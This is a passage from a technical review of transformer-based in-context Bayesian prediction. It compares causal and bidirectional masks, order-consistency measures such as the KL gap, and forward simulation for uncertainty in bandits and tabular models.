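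Young leaves open whether a similar bound holds for attention. There is reason to doubt it, because one new point can dominate a transformer's prediction even in a large context. For example, if 100 context points each have an attention score of 0 and a new point has a score of 10, the new point receives a weight of 0.995.

A better test of consistency is to predict $y_*$ and then $y_\dagger$, predict them again in the reverse order, and compare the two joint distributions. For an exact Gaussian process, the two distributions are the same, as the running example showed.

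### Order between the columns of a table

Klötergens and colleagues apply this kind of test to transformers for tables, but they swap two columns of one row instead of two rows. For example, a model can predict a wine's colour and then its quality given the colour, or its quality and then its colour given the quality. Factorisation consistency requires both orders to give the same joint distribution. Marginalisation consistency requires only that the prediction for quality stay the same whether the model ignores colour or averages over its own predictions for colour. Factorisation consistency implies marginalisation consistency, but the reverse does not hold.

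Every model tested violated both requirements on every dataset, in classification and in regression. Sampling error cannot explain the classification violations, because the sums were computed exactly. On the marginalisation test, TabFM had the smallest average violation on five of the ten classification datasets, TabDPT on four and the third version of TabPFN on one.

By the bound given earlier, these violations show that the models' predictions differ from the true distribution. The models could still be Bayesian, because the predictions being compared use different training data. When the model predicts without colour, the colour column is missing from the training rows too.

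Exact Bayesian prediction can fail the test too. Suppose column B is a fair coin, and column A either always copies B or is always 1, with equal prior probability. The single training row has a 1 in both columns. Given only column A, the probability that A copies B falls to 1/3, so the next A is 1 with probability 5/6. Given both columns, the row is equally likely under either hypothesis, so the probability of copying stays at 1/2. The next A is then certain to be 1 if B is 1, and has a 1/2 chance of being 1 if B is 0. Averaging over B gives a probability of 3/4 instead of 5/6.

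The exact Bayesian predictor therefore violates marginalisation consistency by 1/12 and, by the implication above, also violates factorisation consistency. With more training rows, both of its routes would usually approach the true distribution, so the violation would shrink. A large violation is therefore stronger evidence against a model on a large table than on a small one.

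## Causal masks compared with bidirectional context masks

A bidirectional context mask guarantees context invariance but not exchangeability, and it requires a lot of computation to add each new data point. A causal mask requires little computation to add a point, but it lets the order of the points affect the predictions. Three studies suggest that a causal mask causes little or no loss of accuracy when the context is in random order, but that the order can matter more when it follows a pattern.

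### The trade between the two masks

A model with a bidirectional mask has to encode the whole context again after each new point, which takes about $i^2$ comparisons per layer for $i$ points. A model with a causal mask and a cache makes only $i$ comparisons. Over a stream of 1,000 points, the total per layer is 334 million comparisons with the bidirectional mask and 0.5 million with the causal mask.

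A causal mask also allows a training loss at every prefix of the sequence. With five points, a single pass can score the prediction of $y_2$ from one point, $y_3$ from two, and so on up to $y_5$ from four. This works because the representations of the first three points contain no information about $y_4$. Under a bidirectional mask they would, so the model could copy $y_4$ instead of predicting it. A model with a bidirectional context mask, such as TNP-D, therefore trains on only one context size per pass.

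The disadvantage of a causal mask is that it fixes each point's representation when the point arrives. Suppose that it takes ten points to reveal how quickly a function varies. With a bidirectional mask, the model can use all ten to encode the first point, whereas with a causal mask it encodes the first point without the other nine. The harm is probably limited, because a target attends to all the context points and can combine the early representations with later ones that draw on more of the context.

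### Three ways to reduce order dependence

Ye and Namkoong compared ways of making a transformer less sensitive to order. Their baseline was a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, with 9 million parameters and a causal mask. The task was Bayesian linear regression, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise and the weights come from a known Gaussian prior. The exact posterior is available for this problem, so they could measure each model's distance from it. They tried three changes:

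- Data augmentation shuffles the points of each training task. They applied this to GPT-2 with and without positional encodings.
- A regulariser adds a penalty for breaking the martingale property. The penalty is the KL divergence between the model's prediction for the next output and its prediction for the same input one step later, averaged over simulated values of the step in between.
- A modified mask comes with joined tokens for the input-output pairs, padded tokens for the predictions and no positional encodings.

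Even after training on sequences of only 8 points, the model with the modified mask predicted well on much longer ones, while the original GPT-2 did badly. Removing GPT-2's positional encodings helped, but it still performed worse than the modified-mask model. The modified-mask model had about 0.2 million parameters, which Ye and Namkoong count as 41 times fewer than GPT-2.

The better-performing mask is itself causal, so this result does not show an advantage for context invariance. In Ye and Namkoong's description, each real point attends to itself and to earlier points, and each padded token attends to itself and to the real points before it. With several layers, the prediction can therefore depend on the order of the context. Ye and Namkoong call the model the Exchangeable Transformer, but its design guarantees neither exchangeability nor context invariance.

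The comparison also changes several things at once, including the tokens, positional encodings, mask and model size. The positional encodings alone could explain much of GPT-2's trouble with long sequences. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, so after training on 8 points it has no trained vectors for later positions. The result is good evidence for joined tokens without positional encodings, but it doesn't show whether context points should attend to one another in both directions.

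### The same network under both masks

Mittal and colleagues address that question directly by comparing two small transformers that differ only in their masks. Each has four layers and vectors of length 64, and they retrain both models with five random seeds. The data are noisy functions from a Gaussian process with a fixed RBF kernel. The main score is the log loss on a whole list of target outputs, given one at a time.

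With training sequences of up to 100 points, the causal and bidirectional context masks performed about equally well on 10 targets within that length. The causal model learned faster, with up to 20% better training efficiency. When the training sequences had at most 15 points and the test sequences were longer, the causal model's loss was about 10% better. It also did better in an active learning test, where the model chooses which outputs to observe next.

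The 10% advantage is hard to interpret because the log loss of a continuous output depends on its units. Expressing the same outputs in units ten times smaller adds 2.30 nats per target to both models' losses, which changes the percentage but leaves the difference in nats the same.

A plausible reason for the causal model's advantage on long sequences is that its mask keeps part of the computation the same as in training. When a context grows from 15 points to 30, the first 15 have exactly the representations they would have had in training, whereas a network with a bidirectional mask recomputes all 30 from averages over more points than it has ever handled. The every-prefix loss cannot explain the advantage, because Mittal and colleagues trained both models on one context length at a time.

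These results seem to contradict Ye and Namkoong's because Mittal and colleagues, whose team includes Namkoong, class the earlier model among the designs that aim for context invariance. But its published mask makes it a causal model. The two studies also differ in their baselines, tasks and scores. Ye and Namkoong's causal mask beat a language model with positional encodings, measured by distance from an exact posterior for linear functions. Mittal and colleagues' causal mask matched or beat a bidirectional mask, measured by log loss on curves. Both results favour a causal mask applied to joined tokens, and neither shows a benefit from context invariance.

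### Incremental transformer neural processes

Mortimer and colleagues added a causal mask to a TNP to suit it to data that arrive continuously. Their incremental TNP (incTNP) has the same structure as TNP-D, except that each context point attends only to itself and earlier context points. Targets still attend to the whole context, and the model predicts each target separately. The causal buffer described earlier, by contrast, keeps the original context bidirectional and applies a causal mask only to the points added later.

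A second version, incTNP-Seq, has the same structure but trains with a loss at every prefix. It receives each training task twice, once with the outputs and once with zeros in their place, and each zero-padded token attends only to the real points before it. This mask matches TNP-A's with a single context point.

The table gives TNP-D's log-likelihood per target and, for the two incremental models, the difference from TNP-D. The models predict each target separately. The four named datasets are real tabular datasets, but the models were trained only on synthetic ones.

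| Test | TNP-D | incTNP | incTNP-Seq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process curves | 0.431 | −0.013 | −0.002 |
| Synthetic tables | 0.154 | −0.020 | +0.007 |
| Skillcraft | −0.954 | +0.002 | +0.008 |
| Powerplant | −0.008 | +0.002 | +0.003 |
| Elevators | −0.322 | −0.024 | −0.009 |
| Protein | −1.152 | −0.028 | +0.036 |
| Temperature, filling gaps | −1.703 | −0.011 | +0.018 |
| Temperature, forecasting | −2.571 | +0.030 | +0.690 |

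The plain incTNP is slightly worse than TNP-D on five of the eight tests, so the mask itself seems to reduce performance slightly. The every-prefix loss more than makes up for this on most tests. This differs a little from Mittal and colleagues' finding that a causal mask does not reduce performance even without that loss. Their kernel was fixed, whereas Mortimer and colleagues varied how quickly the functions change, which may make reinterpreting early points more useful.

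Most of the differences are small, and each model was trained only once. The published standard errors cover variation between test tasks but not between training runs, so a gap of 0.01 nats might disappear or reverse with another random seed.

The every-prefix loss requires more compute per training step, so Mortimer and colleagues gave TNP-D and incTNP extra steps to match the total compute on the synthetic tasks. Even so, incTNP-Seq had the best peak score and was less sensitive to the choice of learning rate. However, it may also have benefited from seeing longer contexts, because it trains on the context and target points as one sequence. With up to 64 context points and 128 targets, its prefixes reach 191 points, while TNP-D never trains on contexts of more than 64.

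The gain of 0.690 nats on forecasting needs a separate explanation. All the models were trained to fill gaps in 48 hours of weather station readings, with the context in time order. incTNP-Seq also learned to predict each context point from the earlier ones, so its training included some forecasting, while TNP-D's did not. TNP-D also did unusually poorly on this test when it predicted targets separately, and even a plain conditional neural process beat it by 0.181 nats. When the models predicted targets one after another, incTNP-Seq's lead over TNP-D fell to 0.061 nats.

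In this one-at-a-time mode, incTNP-Seq also led TNP-D by 0.002 nats on Gaussian process curves and by 0.016 nats on filling gaps in temperature data. TNP-D took 3.57 times as long on the temperature tasks.

### Long streams

The incremental models were trained on tables with at most 1,024 context rows, but their accuracy generally kept improving as rows arrived in streams of more than 30,000. TNP-D's accuracy did too, so a bidirectional mask does not rule out generalising to long contexts. The main problem with the bidirectional mask is computation time. On a temperature stream of a million points, TNP-D was about 650 times slower than incTNP.

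incTNP is faster than TNP-D, but when the hardware supports efficient attention programs, it uses more memory because it keeps keys and values for every layer. Both models' memory use then grows in proportion to the stream's length. Without such programs, TNP-D's memory use grows with the square of the length, and it could not process more than 50,000 points.

Mortimer and colleagues also tested streams that change behaviour partway through, by switching gradually from one Gaussian process kernel to another. The models had trained only on functions with a single kernel. During the switch, the incremental models' scores fell slightly more sharply than TNP-D's, probably because their stored representations reflected the old behaviour. Their scores recovered as new points arrived, and incTNP-Seq eventually overtook TNP-D.

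### The KL gap

Accuracy alone does not show how much a model's joint probabilities depend on the order of the data. In 2024, Mlodozeniec, Turner and Krueger proposed measuring this by the variance of the log joint probability across random orderings. Their term for how close a prediction rule is to being exchangeable is implicit Bayesianness. Mortimer and colleagues adapt the idea into a KL divergence.

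Let $q$ be the joint distribution that a model's successive predictions define for $n$ data points. Averaging it over all orders gives an exchangeable version,

$$\hat q(z_1,\dots,z_n)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}q(z_{\pi(1)},\dots,z_{\pi(n)}).$$

If the true distribution $p$ is exchangeable, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(\hat q\,\|\,p)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\hat q).$$

The last term, the KL gap, is the part of the model's divergence from the truth that averaging over orders would remove. It is zero only if the model is exchangeable.

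To prove this, multiply and divide by $\hat q$ inside the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{q}{\hat q}\right]+\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{\hat q}{p}\right].$$

The first term is the KL gap. In the second term, the logarithm does not depend on the order of the data, because reordering changes neither $\hat q$ nor $p$. Shuffling each sequence drawn from $q$ therefore leaves the logarithm's average unchanged. The shuffled sequences follow $\hat q$, so the second term equals $\mathrm{KL}(\hat q\,\|\,p)$.

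For example, the context-invariant rule from the previous section gives 110 a probability of 4/9, and 101 and 011 a probability of 1/9 each. Averaging over orders gives each of them 2/9 and leaves the other sequences unchanged. The KL gap is

$$\tfrac49\log2+\tfrac29\log\tfrac12=0.154\text{ nats}.$$

If the true distribution follows Laplace's rule, the total divergence of 0.904 nats splits into 0.750 for the averaged rule and 0.154 for the gap. Context invariance therefore does not make the gap zero, and TNP-D can also have a nonzero gap.

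For regression, the average is over orders of the input-output pairs, and the decomposition holds in expectation over inputs drawn independently from one distribution. The divergence is from the model to the truth, the reverse of the one that training minimises, so the KL gap generally differs from the log-likelihood gained by averaging.

A rule that ignores all data also has a gap of zero, so Mortimer and colleagues report accuracy alongside it.

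### Do causal models have a larger gap?

Mortimer and colleagues compared the models on Gaussian process curves, starting from 20 known points and predicting 40 more in many random orders. They used 2,000 tasks, with 256 orders to estimate $\hat q$ and 128 to estimate the gap. The incremental models' gaps were similar to TNP-D's. WISKI, a fast approximation to Gaussian process prediction for streaming data, had a larger gap and lower accuracy. In a second test with 3 known points and 100 targets, incTNP-Seq's gap was only marginally larger than TNP-D's. Plain incTNP had a slightly larger gap than incTNP-Seq, though within the margin of error.

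They conclude that most of the inconsistency in a stream comes from violating the conditioning condition, which TNP-D also violates. If so, the causal mask adds little further inconsistency.

However, their calculation does not measure the KL gap defined above. At each step it draws an output from the model to evaluate the density, but then adds the true output to the context instead of the drawn one. The predictions for each order therefore depend on which true outputs came earlier. They differ between orders even for an exactly exchangeable model, because later predictions are based on more true outputs than earlier ones.

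Laplace's rule shows the problem when two tosses come up heads and then tails. In the original order, its probability of heads is 1/2 for the first toss and, after the true head, 2/3 for the second. In the reverse order, it is 1/2 for the second toss and, after the true tail, 1/3 for the first. Treating each pair of predictions as a joint distribution and comparing it with the average of the two distributions gives a score of 0.028 nats, although the rule's real KL gap is zero.

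An exact Gaussian process would also score above zero on this test. Similar scores for TNP-D and the incremental models are therefore weak evidence about the mask, because they may largely reflect how much all of these models learn from the same true outputs.

Mortimer and colleagues got better evidence from another experiment, in which they computed the log-likelihood of the same true outputs in different orders and measured how much it varied. An exactly exchangeable model would score zero, because its successive predictions multiply to the same joint probability in any order. TNP-D and incTNP-Seq were about equally sensitive to order, and incTNP was slightly more sensitive. So the conclusion that a causal mask adds little inconsistency still seems right, at least with the every-prefix loss.

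Both tests give the model the true earlier outputs at every step, as does Mittal and colleagues' log loss. This matches predicting from a stream of real measurements, but not generating a long sequence from the model's own predictions, where early errors can build up.

Ye and Namkoong did test models on samples the models had generated. They simulated 100 sequences of 200 further observations, fitted the regression weights to each sequence and compared the results with the exact posterior. Their causal model did far better than the GPT-2 variants, but its accuracy depended heavily on the length of the training sequences. With eight input variables, the KL divergence from the exact posterior was 6.19 nats after training on sequences of 8 points and 0.19 after training on sequences of 128. The comparison did not include a bidirectional mask, so it does not show which mask is better for simulation.

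### How much does context order change a prediction?

For a fixed context, TNP-D's predictions do not depend on the order of the context points, so any order dependence in the incremental models comes from the causal mask. Mortimer and colleagues measured how much this dependence worsens the score by averaging each prediction over 100 random orders of the context. If order made no difference, averaging would not change the score.

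| Test | incTNP gain | incTNP-Seq gain |
|---|---|---|
| Curves, up to 64 context points | 0.0062 | 0.0053 |
| Curves, up to 512 context points | 0.0017 | 0.0012 |
| Synthetic tables | 0.0073 | 0.0060 |

These gains are small, and averaging over 10 orders gives most of the benefit. With 100 orders, incTNP-Seq beat TNP-D by 0.004 nats per target on both sets of curves and by 0.014 on the tables. Averaging improves predictions on a small fixed dataset with little extra compute, but in a stream it requires a separate cache for every order.

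Mortimer and colleagues also used a KL divergence to compare the prediction from one context order with the average over many orders. With 8 context points and 10 targets, incTNP-Seq was less sensitive to order than incTNP. Both varied less than TNP-A's estimates from 50 random samples and more than its estimates from 100. TNP-A is invariant to context order, so its variation is only sampling noise. The causal models' order dependence is therefore about as large as an ordinary approximation error.

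Random orders may not reveal the worst case, though. Mortimer and colleagues trained a version of incTNP-Seq that can start with an empty context, then used its predicted variance to choose the order of the points. Always adding the highest-variance point next scored in the top 1% of a million random shuffles. Always adding the lowest-variance point scored well below every shuffle.

Each score is an average over 4,096 tasks, which makes the spread between random shuffles about 64 times narrower than for a single task. A score can therefore fall outside the range of the shuffles without a large loss on any one task. The result still matters because many real streams resemble the bad order. The point with the lowest predicted variance usually lies close to one already observed, so a sensor moving slowly across an area would produce a similar sequence.

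A user with a fixed dataset can avoid such an order by shuffling the data or putting the most uncertain points first. A user with a live stream can't reorder it, but can train the model on data in the order it will arrive, as Mortimer and colleagues did for the temperature readings.

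## Telling noise from ignorance

A model can give the correct probability for the next outcome without showing whether more data would improve its predictions. Mittal and colleagues illustrate this with two coins. Coin A is fair, and coin B has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The next toss of either coin has a 50% chance of heads, so a model that outputs only this probability gives the same answer for both. But one toss of coin B reveals the result of every later toss, while no number of tosses makes coin A predictable.

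The difference matters to someone who wants as many heads as possible from ten tosses and can switch coins at any time. That person should toss coin B first. If it lands heads, the other nine tosses of B will too. If it lands tails, switching to coin A for the other nine will give 4.5 heads on average. This yields 7.25 heads on average, compared with 5 from coin A alone, but the two predictions of 50% give no reason to start with B.

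The variance of the next outcome contains both kinds of uncertainty. Let $D$ be the data so far and $\theta$ everything that unlimited data would reveal about the process. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

where the outer average and variance are over the posterior for $\theta$. Counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, the total is 0.25 for each coin. For coin A all of it is aleatoric, and for coin B all of it is epistemic. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* gives a similar split for entropy. There, the epistemic part is the information that one more outcome is expected to provide about $\theta$, which is 0 nats for coin A and 0.693 nats for coin B.

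The same problem arises with continuous outcomes. Suppose that each measurement equals an unknown mean $\theta$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\tau^2$. After $t$ measurements, the posterior for $\theta$ is Gaussian with some mean $a_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$, and the prediction for the next measurement is

$$y_{t+1}\sim N(a_t,\;\sigma_t^2+\tau^2).$$

A predicted variance of 1 could combine an epistemic variance of $\sigma_t^2=0.9$ with a noise variance of $\tau^2=0.1$, or the reverse. One more measurement would reduce the variance of $\theta$ to 0.09 in both cases, which removes 90% of the epistemic variance in the first case but only 10% in the second.

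However, after one more measurement, the predicted variance would be 0.19 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. If a model predicts well from every context, the way its predictions change with new data therefore contains the missing information.

### Simulating the future

Forward simulation extracts this information by sampling an output from the model, adding it to the context and repeating. For coin B, the first simulated toss determines all the others, so half the simulations are all heads and half are all tails. For coin A, the share of heads in 100 simulated tosses is usually within about 10 percentage points of 50%. The spread in the share of heads across simulations therefore distinguishes the two coins.

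Ye and Namkoong explain why this works in general, and credit the idea to de Finetti. The argument has four steps:

- If the model is exchangeable for sequences of any length, its simulated outcomes behave like independent draws from a process with a fixed $\theta$, by de Finetti's theorem.
- Because each simulation starts from the observed data, its $\theta$ is a draw from the model's posterior given those data.
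- The average of a long simulation converges to the mean outcome under that $\theta$, by the law of large numbers.
- If the model's predictions are also correct, its posterior is the true one.

Each long simulation thus yields one draw from the posterior for the mean. Its outcomes contain noise, but averaging them removes most of it. In the Gaussian example, the average of $J$ simulated measurements has variance $\sigma_t^2+\tau^2/J$. With $J=100$, this is 0.901 in the first case and 0.109 in the second.

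We can apply the method to a function by having the model simulate repeated measurements at the same input. In the running example with noise, the predicted variance at $x=1$ is 0.766, of which 0.666 is epistemic. Averages of 20 simulated measurements there would have a variance of 0.671.

An exchangeable model can still be incorrect. If its prior is bad, it gives valid posterior draws for the wrong prior. Exchangeability matters as a separate requirement only for imperfect models, which include all trained networks.

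*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) shows that exchangeability is unnecessary if the quantity of interest is the average of a fixed number of outcomes. For example, a news site may want to know what share of its next 10,000 visitors would click on an article. If the model's joint distribution is correct, the chain rule alone guarantees that simulating the missing clicks gives a valid draw of that share.

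### Errors in long simulations

The first step of Ye and Namkoong's argument requires more than context invariance. A context-invariant model may still violate the martingale property. Its simulated outcomes then need not correspond to any fixed $\theta$, and its predictions can drift as it adds its own outputs to the context.

Suppose we multiply the probability of heads under Laplace's rule by 0.99. The new rule is context invariant because it depends only on the numbers of heads and tails. It gives the first toss a 49.5% chance of heads, but the average probability across its own simulations falls to 47.7% after 100 tosses and 45.6% after 10,000, and reaches zero in the limit. The share of heads in an infinitely long simulation would therefore always be zero, whereas under Laplace's rule every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A longer simulation averages out more noise but also gives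 the probability more time to drift, so lengthening the simulation does not always help when the model is imperfect.

Work on physical systems points to the same danger. *SJEPA* (2026), which describes a model of how a system changes over time, warns that a model can be well calibrated one step ahead but poorly calibrated over many steps. The model feeds uncertain states back into itself, its errors compound, and the simulation may enter regions that were rare in training. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) reports that when language models extended simulations of physical equations, their errors grew with each step, yet their predictions could become more confident. These data have a natural order, so the results illustrate the mechanism but don't show how large the problem is for exchangeable data.

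Cai and colleagues give a more reassuring result. For a single sequence of outcomes, they show that the average KL divergence between the true distribution of the future and the simulated one is at most the model's excess log loss, which is its total loss over a full sequence minus the lowest possible loss. By the chain rule, the divergence for a whole sequence is the sum of the average divergences at each step, so errors add up rather than multiply. An excess of 0.0001 nats per step comes to 0.05 nats over 500 steps. By Pinsker's inequality, this limits the error in the probability of any event to 16 percentage points.

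Cai and colleagues state this bound for the divergence from the simulated distribution to the true one, but their proof covers the reverse direction. This limits the guarantee, because the reverse divergence penalises a model only weakly for occasionally producing nonsense. If 1% of a model's simulations are nonsense and the rest are exact, its excess loss is at most about 0.01 nats.

The bound also applies only to sequences of the lengths and kinds on which the loss is low. This fits Ye and Namkoong's earlier result that training on longer sequences made simulated posteriors much more accurate.

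### How much information one-step predictions lose

One-step inference makes a factorised prediction of the future, while many-step inference updates the prediction after each outcome. Mittal and colleagues calculate the average difference in log-likelihood between the two for a model whose predictions are correct. For future outcomes $y_{t+1},\dots,y_T$, it is

$$\sum_{i=t+1}^{T} I\big(y_i;\,y_{t+1:i-1}\mid y_{1:t}\big),$$

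where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of nats that the earlier future outcomes reveal about $y_i$ given the data so far. The first term is zero because no future outcome precedes $y_{t+1}$.

For 50 tosses of coin A, every term is zero. For coin B, the first toss reveals the other 49, so the loss is $49\ln2=34.0$ nats.

In the Gaussian example, let $r=\sigma_t^2/\tau^2$ be the ratio of epistemic variance to noise variance. For $K$ future measurements, the sum is then

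$$\tfrac12\big(K\ln(1+r)-\ln(1+Kr)\big).$$

If the epistemic variance equals the noise variance and there are $K=50$ future measurements, the loss is $\tfrac12(50\ln2-\ln51)\approx15.4$ nats. With two future measurements, it falls to 0.14 nats. If the epistemic variance is a hundredth of the noise variance, the loss is 0.05 nats even with 50 measurements. When little remains to be learned, one-step inference therefore adds little loss in scoring outcomes, but it can still lead to bad decisions.

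### Thompson sampling

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Thompson sampling draws one plausible average reward for each option from the posterior and chooses the option with the highest draw. The agent therefore chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, and explores less as the posterior narrows.

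Sampling a single next reward for each option resembles Thompson sampling, but the noise in that reward never fades. Mittal and colleagues prove that this can cause linear regret, meaning that the total loss grows in proportion to the number of choices. In their proof, one option always gives a reward of 0, and the other has a known negative mean $\mu$ and noise with standard deviation $\tau$. The agent wrongly chooses the second option whenever its sampled reward is positive. With $\mu=-0.5$ and $\tau=1$, this happens 31% of the time and adds an average of 0.154 to the regret per step, or 154 over 1,000 steps. Thompson sampling would never make this mistake, because it would compare the known means.

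The agent in this example has nothing to learn, but the same problem arises in any bandit with noisy rewards. An agent that keeps trying an option eventually knows its mean reward almost exactly, yet sampled noise can still lead it to the wrong choice. By contrast, the regret of exact Thompson sampling grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of steps.

Mittal and colleagues also tested the two methods with trained transformers, using two options with Gaussian rewards. Each option's mean reward had a prior mean of 0. For the first option, the prior standard deviation of the mean and the standard deviation of the noise were both 0.5. For the second, they were 0.9 and 0.1, respectively. Over 100 steps, averaging 100 simulated rewards per option led to up to 60% less regret than sampling one.

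### Active learning

A common rule in active learning is to label the input with the most uncertain prediction. If that uncertainty includes noise, the rule can waste labels on inputs whose outcomes are unpredictable anyway. The same problem arises in medical testing, where testing a patient whose outcome is inherently uncertain may do little to improve a diagnostic model.

Mittal and colleagues built a test with inputs in 100 clusters. Outputs within a cluster were closely related, and some clusters were much noisier than others. For each candidate input, the many-step method ran 20 simulations of 20 outcomes each, averaged the outcomes in each simulation, and measured the variance across those averages. It matched the predictive accuracy of the one-step method with about a tenth of the labels.

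The test is designed to favour many-step inference. If the noise were the same everywhere, it would add equally to every candidate's variance and leave their ranking unchanged, so an accurate one-step model would choose the same inputs. A tenfold saving therefore shows what is possible when noise varies a lot, and typical savings could be much smaller. The simulations also require up to 400 predictions per candidate, and with only 20 averages the estimated variance is typically off by about a third.

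### Generating the missing outcomes

Cai and colleagues had already developed this approach to bandits in 2024. They treat uncertainty as missing data in a table with a row for each option and a column for each step, where each entry is the outcome that choice would produce. The agent has seen only a few entries. At each step, its model simulates the missing ones, and the agent chooses the option with the highest average in the completed table. It then discards the simulated entries and records the real outcome. If the model is correct, this is exact Thompson sampling.

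The details of the simulation matter. Cai and colleagues used the same trained model to compare several ways to choose an option. The two-coin example shows how three of them differ.

| Score for each option | Coin A | Coin B | Behaviour in a bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled reward | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Explores forever |
| Average of many independent samples | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | Hardly explores |
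| Average of many samples, each added to the context | About 0.5 | 0 or 1 | Explores while there is something to learn |

The first method had linear regret in the experiment. The second also did badly in the long run, because averaging independent samples only recovers the predicted mean. The benefit of forward simulation therefore comes from updating the context after each sample.

Their main theorem links prediction to decisions. For $A$ options, rewards between 0 and 1 and $T$ steps, the average regret per step is at most

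$$\sqrt{\frac{A\ln A}{2T}}+\sqrt{\frac{A}{2}\,\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the model's excess log loss on one option's full sequence of outcomes. The theorem assumes that the true outcomes are exchangeable over time and independent across options, but the model itself does not have to be exchangeable.

With 10 options and 1,000 steps, the first term is 0.107, and an excess loss of 0.01 nats adds 0.224. That is large on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound is useful mainly for showing what regret depends on.

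The second term does not shrink with more steps. If the model wrongly gives an option a 1 in 1,000 chance of being best, the agent will try it about once in 1,000 steps and may never collect the data that would correct the mistake. Cai and colleagues construct an example in which such an error keeps the regret per step constant.

In a synthetic test with 10 options, a flexible neural network came close to the regret of exact Thompson sampling with the true prior. Another test simulated news recommendation with about 11,000 real articles, using headlines to predict clicks before any reader had seen an article. Intervals for the click rates of 2,280 new articles had the intended coverage. An ensemble of 50 networks had very poor coverage, probably because it measured disagreement about the average click rate of articles with similar headlines and missed how much a single article can differ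 from that average. Using headlines and past data lowered regret only modestly compared with Thompson sampling that started from a uniform prior.

The sequence models in these tests were small networks that received a summary of past outcomes. A transformer encoded the headlines, but no transformer processed the sequence of data points. For clicks, the summary needs only the numbers of clicks and non-clicks, so the prediction is context invariant, meaning that it does not depend on the order of past outcomes. The results therefore suggest that forward simulation can work well without guaranteed exchangeability if the model predicts accurately.

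Cai and colleagues usually simulated 500 outcomes per option, which worked about as well as simulating all the missing ones. Shorter simulations increased regret. If an article's click rate is known to be 5%, a single simulated outcome has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points from noise alone, while the average of 500 has a standard deviation of 1 point.

*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to problems in which the best option depends on the user. The agent fits a decision rule to each completed table and follows it for the current user. The rule can include fairness or resource constraints. In two tests with 10 options and 500 steps, the method had clearly lower regret than three rules that used the same model without forward simulation. Models with lower prediction loss also led to lower regret, as the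 theory suggests.

### Avoiding long simulations

Simulating hundreds of outcomes for every option at every step is slow. *PFN-TS* (Tan, Ng and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates epistemic variance from the real data, by tracking how much a prior-data fitted network's predicted mean changes as its context grows. For a simple average of measurements with noise variance $\tau^2$, the change in the average caused by the $i$th measurement has a variance of about $\tau^2/i^2$. Multiplying the squared changes by $i^2` therefore recovers $\tau^2$, and dividing by the number of measurements $n$ gives the epistemic variance, $\tau^2/n$. The method uses contexts of 2, 4, 8 and so on, so 1,024 data points require only ten contexts. It assumes that any violations of the martingale property shrink quickly as data accumulate.

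They tested it with the second version of TabICL on bandits with 10,000 steps. It had the lowest regret on all six synthetic problems based on a standard family of nonlinear functions, and on six of eight problems made from real classification datasets. Thompson sampling with a linear model did better on a linear problem, with a regret of 67 compared with 261. Sampling noisy rewards from the network's one-step predictions did substantially worse than sampling mean rewards, which confirms the earlier findings with a much larger model. But always choosing the option with the highest predicted mean was sometimes competitive, so careful exploration matters less when the best option is easy to identify.

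*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* shortens the simulation by choosing a few extra inputs, simulating their outputs and measuring how uncertain the target remains. On average, the remaining uncertainty is an upper bound on the noise, so the method tends to understate epistemic uncertainty. For coin B, one simulated toss leaves no uncertainty, and the method correctly attributes all the original uncertainty to ignorance. In the Gaussian example with $\sigma_t^2=\tau^2=1$, one simulated measurement gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the noise variance and nine give 1.1. The bound holds only if the model's predictions are consistent with a single Bayesian model.

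### Why one-step uncertainty could work in the wheel bandit

The TNPs had low regret in the wheel bandit even though Nguyen and Grover used only one-step predictions. This is probably because the rewards have very little noise. Cai and colleagues note that the benchmarks in Nguyen and Grover's paper and similar ones have almost none. When $\tau^2$ is tiny, $\sigma_t^2+\tau^2$ is almost entirely epistemic, so one-step uncertainty is a good guide to how much the agent can still learn.

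The decision rule probably helped too. Cai and colleagues list Nguyen and Grover among those who sample a single reward, but Nguyen and Grover's agent in the wheel bandit added a multiple of the predicted standard deviation to the predicted mean. If all options have the same noise, this bonus is the same for each once their means are known, and no longer affects the choice. When the noise differs between options, the agent can keep choosing a worse one however much data it collects. For example, if one option has a mean of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a mean of 0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 1, adding one standard deviation gives scores of 1.1 and 1.5, so the agent chooses the second, worse option.

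Both explanations are inferences, which rerunning the wheel bandit with larger and unequal noise would test.

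## Posterior samples from tabular models

Forward simulation can measure uncertainty about more than an average reward. For example, a doctor with records of 100 patients may want to know how steeply blood pressure rises with age, and how uncertain that slope is. TabPFN can predict a new patient's blood pressure, but it has no parameter for the slope. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) describes a way to get this uncertainty from predictions alone. Two research groups have applied this method to TabPFN, but disagree about whether TabPFN's predictions are consistent enough for the method to work.

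### The martingale posterior

Fong and colleagues treat statistical uncertainty as a problem of missing data. With records of the whole population, the doctor could simply calculate the slope. Their method simulates the missing records:

- Choose a predictive rule, which gives a distribution for the next observation after any set of data.
- Choose a quantity that the whole population would determine, such as a mean or the slope of the best-fitting line.
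- Simulate further observations one at a time, adding each to the data, and compute the quantity from the real and simulated data together.
- Repeat the simulation many times. The distribution of the results is the martingale posterior.

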